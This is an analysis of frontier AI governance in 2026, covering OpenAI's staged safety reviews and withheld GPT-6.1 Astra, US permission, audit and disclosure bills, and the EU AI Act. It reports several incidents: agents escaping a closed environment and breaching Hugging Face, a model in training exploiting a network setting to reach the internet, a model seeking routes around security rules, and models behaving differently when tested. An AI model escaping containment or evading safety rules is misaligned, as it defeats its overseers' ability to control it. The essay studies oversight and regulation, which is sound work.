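OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports results from vetted access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and all four now have fixes. Poland's cyber response team found six in the operating system of a widely used brand of router, and the manufacturer fixed them. In a wider European review of 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. OpenAI chose these examples, and the European review also used other companies' models. The examples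 still show vetted users getting flaws repaired, which open-source maintainers in Project Glasswing struggled to do.

### GPT-6.1 Astra fails the review

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

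Customers want a persistent agent, one that tries another route when a web page fails to load. But the same model may also look for another route when a security rule blocks it, which is how the July attack began. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore failed for a different reason from the one that had slowed GPT-6 Astra. The concern with GPT-6 Astra was its cyber ability, so OpenAI limited who could use that ability. Limiting access helps much less when the model may exceed its instructions, because it can do so even when the customer is honest.

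OpenAI was already on alert because, on 20 September, a model in training had used a faulty network setting to reach the internet and send questions to an outside chatbot. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

It is hard to say whether holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was correct or a false alarm. Jain's statement gave no failure rate, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (alignment means a model behaves as its developer intends) acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation. A model may also notice that it is being tested and act differently. In one study, OpenAI found that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, so such tests can make a model look worse than it is. But models with better test scores also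 tended to behave better in real use, so a clear decline in scores from one version to the next would still be a good reason to hold back the newer one.

The public lost fairly little when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra and missed only the improvement. In November, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back. By 3 December, 66 days after the announcement, it had published safety documents for GPT-6.2.

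### A check at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company now reviews a model from training to release. The company divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
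| Research | A closed environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it |
| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Training in good behaviour, classifiers and monitoring | More safety tests and simulated attacks, with outside testers for the most capable models |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Training in good behaviour, classifiers and investigation of misuse | None, but monitoring continues |

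The move to internal use matters because the model can then change OpenAI's own code and send confidential data outside the company, even though the public cannot yet use it. Before allowing internal use, OpenAI replays records of real work in Codex to see how the model would have acted. It also installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

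Some of the new controls are meant to detect attacks faster. OpenAI replayed the July attack with its new monitoring in place, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than detecting a new attack would be, because OpenAI designed the monitoring after studying the July one.

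In the September incident, monitoring flagged the model within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞, staff did not stop the work until two and a half hours had passed. Under OpenAI's August rule, staff were to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If this alert was in that class, they took about five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it will help only if someone gives the order promptly.

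OpenAI has also started to write safety cases for training. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Sam Altman said in September that the company prepares one before certain reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to raise a model's abilities significantly. A developer has to argue that a model will be safe to train before knowing what the training will produce, without the decades of experience with similar systems that a nuclear operator can draw on. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI therefore calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

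The guidelines published with that post require developers to track how often a model detects that it is being tested, and to set a level at which they stop the run. Developers should also use versions of the model in training to attack their own closed environments, and store records where an agent cannot alter them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a good safety case for training does not settle whether OpenAI should let its staff or customers use the model.

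### What outsiders can verify

OpenAI says in its November post that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Outsiders can confirm parts of this, because the company announced its pauses with dates and did not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public when it had planned to. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

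Nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra would have come out under the old rules, so outsiders cannot measure the delay. They also cannot tell how often a review stopped a model that OpenAI never announced. The formal steps leave room for discretion. OpenAI writes that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, wording that does not commit it to a review every time. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but when staff disagree, the same internal group decides.

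On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements for staff from four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage that a pre-release check would miss. Apollo will send six people for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot demand that it remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions.

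This falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but says that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. Von Arx's objection is serious because interviews and messages are where an assessor would learn of a warning that managers had overruled.

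California sued OpenAI in November, and the case may reveal more, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not show a visiting researcher. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company put growth and speed ahead of safety.

### The cost of pausing alone

OpenAI sets its own safety requirements, so it can also relax them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the company's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not rise. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because once a rival's dangerous model is available, OpenAI can argue that a similar model of its own adds little risk.

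Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, had contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

An example with invented numbers shows why a lead matters. Suppose two equal developers would each lose 1 in delayed sales by pausing for a month, and a developer pausing alone would lose another 3 in customers to its rival. If each values the added safety at 2, both gain 1 by pausing together, but either would lose 2 by pausing alone. A developer with a large lead would lose fewer customers, so it could afford to pause first. The example leaves out the benefit of a pause to everyone else, which may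 be much larger than 2.

Yet both companies paused in the summer of 2026 without any law requiring it. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. It said in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused in July and August, and again in September. Voluntary restraint is therefore possible despite competition. But the main pauses in training came after models had already escaped closed environments, when continuing would have risked lawsuits and the loss of customers' trust. A company has a much weaker incentive to stop when it has only a worrying test result, though OpenAI did stop for that reason with GPT-6.1 Astra.

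Altman supports a federal framework with the same safety requirements for every frontier developer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later proposal by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI that would require developers to show that their safeguards work before going past agreed levels of capability. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI wants the first check to be how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said at what level the check would apply or what a developer would have to do to pass.

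## Bills and state laws: permission, audit or disclosure

Many legislators want binding rules to replace companies' own frameworks and the voluntary federal review. A permission law requires the developer to wait for a government decision before release. An audit law requires an outside organisation to examine the developer, but the developer can keep releasing models during the audit. A disclosure law requires the developer to publish its safety plans and test results, but allows it to release the model the same day.

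By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had such laws, while Congress had passed none of the federal bills. Any bills still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Permission: the American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The reviews under the executive order cover only cyber capabilities.

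The NSA would have 30 days, with one 30-day extension allowed. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. The bill is before the House Intelligence Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Suppose a developer submits a new model on 1 March 2027 and would need 14 days to make any changes the NSA recommends.

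| What the NSA does | Earliest release | Days of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 30 days and recommends no changes | 31 March | 30 |
| Takes 30 days and recommends changes | 14 April | 44 |
| Extends the review and recommends no changes | 30 April | 60 |
| Extends the review and recommends changes | 14 May | 74 |
| Misses the first deadline without extending it | 31 March | 30 |
| Misses the extended deadline | 30 April | 60 |

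If the developer substantially modifies the model later, the model has to go through the process again. A version submitted on 1 July would come out between 31 July and 30 August, or two weeks later if there are changes.

With the invented numbers from the opening example, extending a review raises the break-even chance of harm from 5.9% to 10.9%. The NSA should therefore extend a review only when it finds something worrying in the first 30 days. But an agency that gets the blame for dangers it misses may extend most reviews.

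Developers may deploy a model if the NSA misses its review deadline, so an overloaded agency would let models through unexamined. The agency might also avoid missing a deadline by recommending further tests on the last day. The law could prevent this by requiring the agency to name a specific danger, and a change that would fix it, in each recommendation.

Gottheimer argued for compulsory review in June, in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's handling of Mythos showed responsible developers working with the government by choice, but that nobody can count on every developer to do so. This is a good argument for making some review compulsory, but it does not show that every covered model needs 30 days.

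### How many updates would need a review

Developers constantly change their models to fix faults, add skills or adjust what the models refuse to do. Delays could depend more on how many of these changes count as "substantial modifications" than on the 30-day limit.

Suppose that five developers each release three new models and 12 updates a year, and that the reviewing office can complete four reviews a month, as in the earlier queue example. If no updates require review, the office receives 1.25 submissions a month, and each waits about 3 days for its review to begin. If a quarter of the updates require review, it receives 2.5 a month and the wait is about 13 days. If all of them do, it receives 6.25 a month, which is more than it can review, and at least 36% of submissions would reach the deadline without a finished review. Some of those might be dangerous new models that waited behind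 minor updates.

A broad definition of "substantial modification" could also delay safety repairs, such as the new classifier that Anthropic trained to end the Fable 5 shutdown. If a new safeguard counted as a substantial modification, a developer might have to leave a known jailbreak open, or keep the model offline, for a month while the NSA reviewed the repair.

Counting computing power does not separate minor updates from major ones. Another House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (text from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run into several small ones. But a model originally trained with 2 × 10^26 operations stays above the threshold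 after any update, even one that adds only 10^24 operations, or 0.5%.

That matters little if the developer only has to publish another document, but a great deal if it has to wait 30 days. A permission law needs a test based on what has changed. For example, an update could require review if the model's score on dangerous tasks rises by more than a set margin, or if the developer weakens a safeguard. The developer could notify the NSA of other updates and release them at once. Some developers would misreport their scores, so the agency would have to check a sample.

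### Audit: examining the developer

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies, a consultancy. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement. Virginia has only told officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work.

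The main federal proposal for audits began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published on 4 June. It covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the sponsors therefore split it up. The House Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July and which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

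The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, says the organisation would assess on an ongoing basis whether the developer's safety plan, management and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Ongoing assessment suits frontier AI better than a yearly audit. A model released at a random time would wait six months on average for the next yearly audit, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra just over four months after GPT-5.5. An annual auditor will therefore often examine a model only after its successor has come out, though the auditor may still learn a lot about how the company makes decisions.

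Releases continue during an audit, so almost no benefit is lost to delay. This comparison with permission assumes that an audit leads a developer to stop only 5% of harmful models before release and causes no false alarms. The other numbers come from the worked example. When the chance of harm is 5%, the audit is worth 2.5 days of benefit per model and the 30-day review is worth −5.7. When the chance is 20%, the audit is worth 10 and the review about 85. They are worth the same when the chance is about 6.5%. The 5% stopping rate is a guess, and the example leaves out the auditors' fees, but it shows why a weak audit can be better than a strict review for low-risk models and much worse for high-risk ones.

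Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let developers pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. This condition would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator may still soften its findings to keep the client. If the Commerce Department licensed evaluators, they would risk losing their licences by doing so. A regulator could go further and assign evaluators to developers.

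In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also accepted outside auditors, along with internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company could ignore a bad report. Its main use may be to build up the auditing profession before a law requires audits. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, told the conference Saxena covered that both the large developers and safety advocates already support third-party audits and disclosure.

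### Disclosure: publish and release

California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose safety information but not to get approval before releasing a model. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

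*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the problem SB 53 is meant to address. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. State officials can then check the companies' claims and use the evidence to write better laws.

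A disclosure law can prevent harm before release only if developers act differently because they know others will read their reports. A company may run a test it would otherwise have skipped, or hesitate to release a model with an embarrassing result. But if it publishes a worrying report and releases the model an hour later, outsiders have no time to act. A short gap between the report and the release, perhaps a week for models with high scores on dangerous tasks, would give outsiders time to respond and delay the release much less than a 30-day review.

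After almost a year of SB 53, the Carnegie report recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that improve themselves without people. The first two recommendations concern the state's ability to check what companies tell it, which suggests that SB 53 has so far relied more on trust than on verification. Officials still have to decide how detailed the companies' plans should be and which incident reports to read first.

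SB 53 has had more influence on other legislators. New York and Illinois followed it, as did the disclosure section of the Great American AI Act. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

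### Which models escape, and who decides

All of these laws and bills leave out most AI models. They sort models mainly by size and developers by wealth, because both are easier to measure than how dangerous a model is.

| Law or bill | What it covers | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act: permission | New or substantially modified "covered" models | The Commerce Department, as far as its regulations define the coverage |
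| FRONTIER Act: audit | Frontier developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | An Under Secretary of Commerce, who can raise the threshold |
| SB 53: disclosure | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | California's legislature |

A university's research model or a hospital's scheduling tool would fall far below these thresholds. But a small model trained for biology could also fall below them and be more dangerous than a large general model. A large developer's new version would still count as a frontier model even if its only improvement were better French.

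Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. The Great American AI Act would have applied its main disclosure duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned $60 million would have been exempt. The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. That definition would cover this laboratory, but not one that had spent the same amount and had no product to sell yet.

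Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to review the revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by rule, with at least 180 days' notice. This would help keep rules from outlasting the risk they were written for. But the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds, so if a smaller company trained a dangerous model, the department would have to ask Congress to lower them. The Great American AI Act took a blunter approach, under which the audit and disclosure rules would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. That would force legislators to reconsider the rules, but a deadlocked Congress could let useful ones lapse.

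States may lose some of their power to set stricter rules. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but ten days later she had not released the text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues note that Politico reported she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

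CCIA, a technology trade group, wants one national standard because companies struggle to follow conflicting state laws. This is a strong argument against 50 different permission systems, since developers would have to wait for the slowest state before releasing a model nationwide. It is a weaker argument against disclosure laws, because a developer can often write one report that satisfies the strictest state. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

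### Stopping a model after release

Audits and published reports prevent harm only if someone can act on them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, another legislation tracker. The bill would combine disclosure and audits with this emergency power, without requiring permission for ordinary releases.

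Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) reports that Lieu wanted the House to pass the bill before January, though it was still in committee in late November.

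The Kill Switch bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, it would exempt a new model in its first months, when people know least about it. The bill also excludes systems that the developer does not offer to others and incidents that happen during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

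Anthropic's draft sets a much higher bar. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control. Commerce officials would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could halt a model on its own. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that a company subject to the rules wrote them. Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, because officials gave it only verbal evidence in the Fable 5 shutdown. But the size of a disaster can be hard to prove before it happens, and a judge who asks for firm evidence may get it too late to prevent the harm.

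### Rasser's review agency

Rasser proposes an agency, built on CAISI, that would review models before release and deal with emergencies afterwards. Congress would give it protected funding, leaders with fixed terms and a duty to explain its findings in writing. A 2024 bill for an AI Safety Review Office, summarised in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), had a similar aim but lapsed.

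An ordinary review would take 30 days and include checks by an accredited third party. For an urgent and credible threat, the agency could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour review. It would have 30 days to get independent experts to check the evidence and to publish or deliver a written decision. The government would have the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. The response would also have to match the danger, so for a narrow jailbreak the agency might require only a repair and monitoring.

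The Fable 5 case shows that most of the benefit of Rasser's rules comes from testing the evidence before issuing an order and from having milder remedies available. Under those rules, officials could have finished an emergency review by 15 June. If the review had confirmed that other public models found the same flaws, the agency would have ordered a repair at most, and customers could have kept using Fable 5. The 30-day limit on its own would have made no difference, since the shutdown lasted only 19 days.

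The 72-hour review would be hard to staff because the agency would need experts on call with access to the model, the jailbreak and comparable models. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times CAISI's 2026 budget, although Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. If 30 days became the standard for every covered model, low-risk updates would cause the same queues as under Gottheimer's bill.

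### Capture, politics and free speech

Critics of a review agency warn of regulatory capture. Rasser replies that the current system is easier to capture, because in June the government acted on one company's unchecked claims about another's product. He is right about June, but a permanent agency would also have trouble staying independent. Few people understand frontier models well enough to review them, and many of them will work for a developer at some point. Since working on Ziosi's report, one co-author has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Written findings would help, because outsiders could compare how the agency treated different companies. Rules on how soon a reviewer may take a job with a developer would also help.

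An administration could also use the agency to punish companies it dislikes. The Commerce Secretary can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will, and one lasted four days. Rasser accepts that the centre is too exposed to politics today and thinks this is why it should be protected by statute. Fixed terms protect officials only as far as the courts let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss them. Deadlines and court appeals may be more reliable because they restrict the agency no matter who runs it.

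The constitutional objection is strongest against permission laws. US courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official approval before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

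Supporters of review can answer that they are regulating what a model can do, such as break into a computer, rather than the opinions it expresses. This argument is fairly strong for a hosted model that carries out attacks, but weaker for an open-weight release, which consists of publishing a file. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that licensing rules for encryption code violated free speech, but the court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Courts have not settled how far free-speech protection extends to a model's weights or answers.

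If the film-censorship standard did apply, Gottheimer's bill would meet part of it, because the review has a time limit and the developer can deploy the model if the government misses the deadline. But a developer that rejected the NSA's recommendations might have to sue to release its model, whereas the standard requires the government to go to court. Congress could fix this by having the NSA's objection expire after a week or two unless the agency asked a judge to extend it. Harmless models would then come out sooner, and the government could still stop a dangerous one if it had evidence to show the judge.

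## The EU AI Act: duties by risk class and postponed deadlines

The European Union had a binding law on AI in 2026, while Congress was still debating its bills. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers anyone who offers AI in the EU's 27 countries, including American developers. It sorts AI by risk, so most products face few duties or none. The strictest duties depend on technical standards and assessment bodies that were late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed those duties six days before they were due to begin.

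### Sorting by use and sorting by capability

The Act has separate rules for AI systems (finished products) and the general-purpose models inside them. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the high-risk areas, including recruitment, credit, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, policing, migration and the courts. AI that keeps a regulated product safe, such as a lift or a medical device, is also high-risk. A small program that ranks job applicants therefore falls under strict rules that don't apply to a much larger model that writes restaurant menus.

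The Act classes a general-purpose model as carrying "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission, the EU's executive, can change the Act's threshold without a new law.

| Product | Required before sale | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit | Self-assessment | The provider |
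| Biometric systems | Self-assessment if the provider follows official standards, otherwise an outside assessment | The provider or an assessment body |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | The assessment that the product's own law requires | The provider or an assessment body |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | A risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office | The developer |

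In a self-assessment, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) makes three checks, and no official has to approve the result. According to DATUREX's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider confirms that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documents show the system meets them too, and that it built and monitors the system as those documents describe.

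The Act therefore requires something like permission only where an outside body must issue a certificate. The Commission may extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other listed uses, but it must first consider whether the assessment bodies have enough capacity, according to the passage of the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. This is sensible because a hiring tool that needed a certificate would join the same queue as a face-recognition system.

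### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Act states the duties for the most capable models only in general terms. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission worked out the details in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter, which the Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. A developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

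A signatory first writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when the model will reach the next tier. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. The signatory must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model.

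The developer then tests the model, trying as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most of these tests. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is eligible for lighter treatment or the developer has searched for such evaluators and found none.

The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is too high, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. This rule covers development and internal use as well as release.

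Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision. The report is due by the day of release, but the developer may deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends a shorter one at once and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. Officials may receive the complete test results as late as three weeks after the public starts using the model.

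Twenty business days of testing take about as long as the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409, but they delay release less because the developer can run the tests while it finishes the model and doesn't have to wait for an official to read the results. However, the AI Office may see a developer's mistake only after release, which is a serious weakness for an open-weight model.

### Lighter treatment for similar models

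The American AI Security Act would require another full review of every "substantially modified" model. The Code handles updates better, because its test is whether a change has made the model more dangerous.

A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. And the developer must not know of any other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that would materially raise the risk.

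The developer makes this comparison for each risk. It could skip new outside tests for cyberattacks if a version writes better French but is no better at hacking. If the version is also no more dangerous in any other respect, the developer need not publish a summary of its report or update the report every six months. The developer must still assess the model before release, but can reuse earlier work that remains valid.

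The main weakness is that the developer makes the comparison itself. It may also use any model released before July 2025 as a reference, even one that never went through the full procedure, provided that it knows the model well and has no reason to think the risks are unacceptable. Small increases can add up. If a developer treats a 2% higher score as minor and uses each version as the reference for the next, ten such increases would raise the score by 22%. Comparing every version with the last one that outside evaluators tested would prevent this.

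The Code also exempts developers from protecting a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. As open-weight models improve, this exemption covers more models without any official changing a rule. Such automatic relaxation is rare in the systems examined so far.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to meet them by following technical standards, which turn a general duty such as "adequate accuracy" into specific tests. Neither the standards nor many of the national authorities were ready in time. In *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, EU lawmakers concede that these delays made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

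The missing standards would have caused particular problems for biometric systems. According to SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, a provider of such a system that has no official standards to follow must go to an outside body instead of assessing itself. The late standards would therefore have sent more companies to assessment bodies that were not ready either.

The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July. The EU took 250 days to change a deadline it expected to miss, and until the last weeks companies had to prepare for a date that might change.

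| High-risk AI | New start date | Postponed by |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

These dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies can plan around them and the standards bodies can't hold up the law indefinitely. But if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in the autumn of 2027.

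The Omnibus also tries to speed up the assessment bodies. Those that already certify medical devices and similar products can use a single application to cover AI as well. The European Union (2026) lets some of them assess high-risk AI for 18 months without the full designation. That permission expires in January 2028, about six months before the duties for these products begin, so the bodies will still need full designation to handle the rush before the deadline.

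### Low-risk firms and the people waiting for protection

The high-risk duties had not begun, so they did not legally stop any company from selling a product. Firms with harmless products still faced uncertainty and paperwork. AI in a regulated product could be high-risk if it was a "safety component", but the Act defined the term too vaguely for companies to tell which products it covered. A lift maker, for example, might have wondered whether software that shortens waiting times counted. The Omnibus makes clear that it does not, because a safety component must be meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property.

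From February 2025, every company that provided or used AI, whatever the risk class, had to ensure that its staff understood it well enough. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* acknowledges that this burdened smaller firms in particular. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. A company whose product belongs to a high-risk area but poses no significant risk must still document why it poses none and register the product in an EU database, although the Omnibus shortens the form. This takes each firm a little work and lets authorities look for misclassified products.

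The postponement also disadvantages people whom high-risk systems assess, because they must wait longer for rules on bias testing, record keeping and human oversight. For example, suppose a hiring tool assesses a million applicants a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them because of a bias that the required tests would have found. It would wrongly reject about 13,000 people over the 16-month postponement. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but an applicant may never learn enough about the tool to bring a case.

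Some public bodies and companies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that this duty now begins on 2 December 2027 and that the Commission's template for the assessment was still a draft in November 2026.

Some products may have much longer than 16 months to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities face a stricter rule. A company could put a hiring tool on sale in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years. It might avoid a major improvement, even one that made the tool fairer, because the change would bring the tool under the Act.

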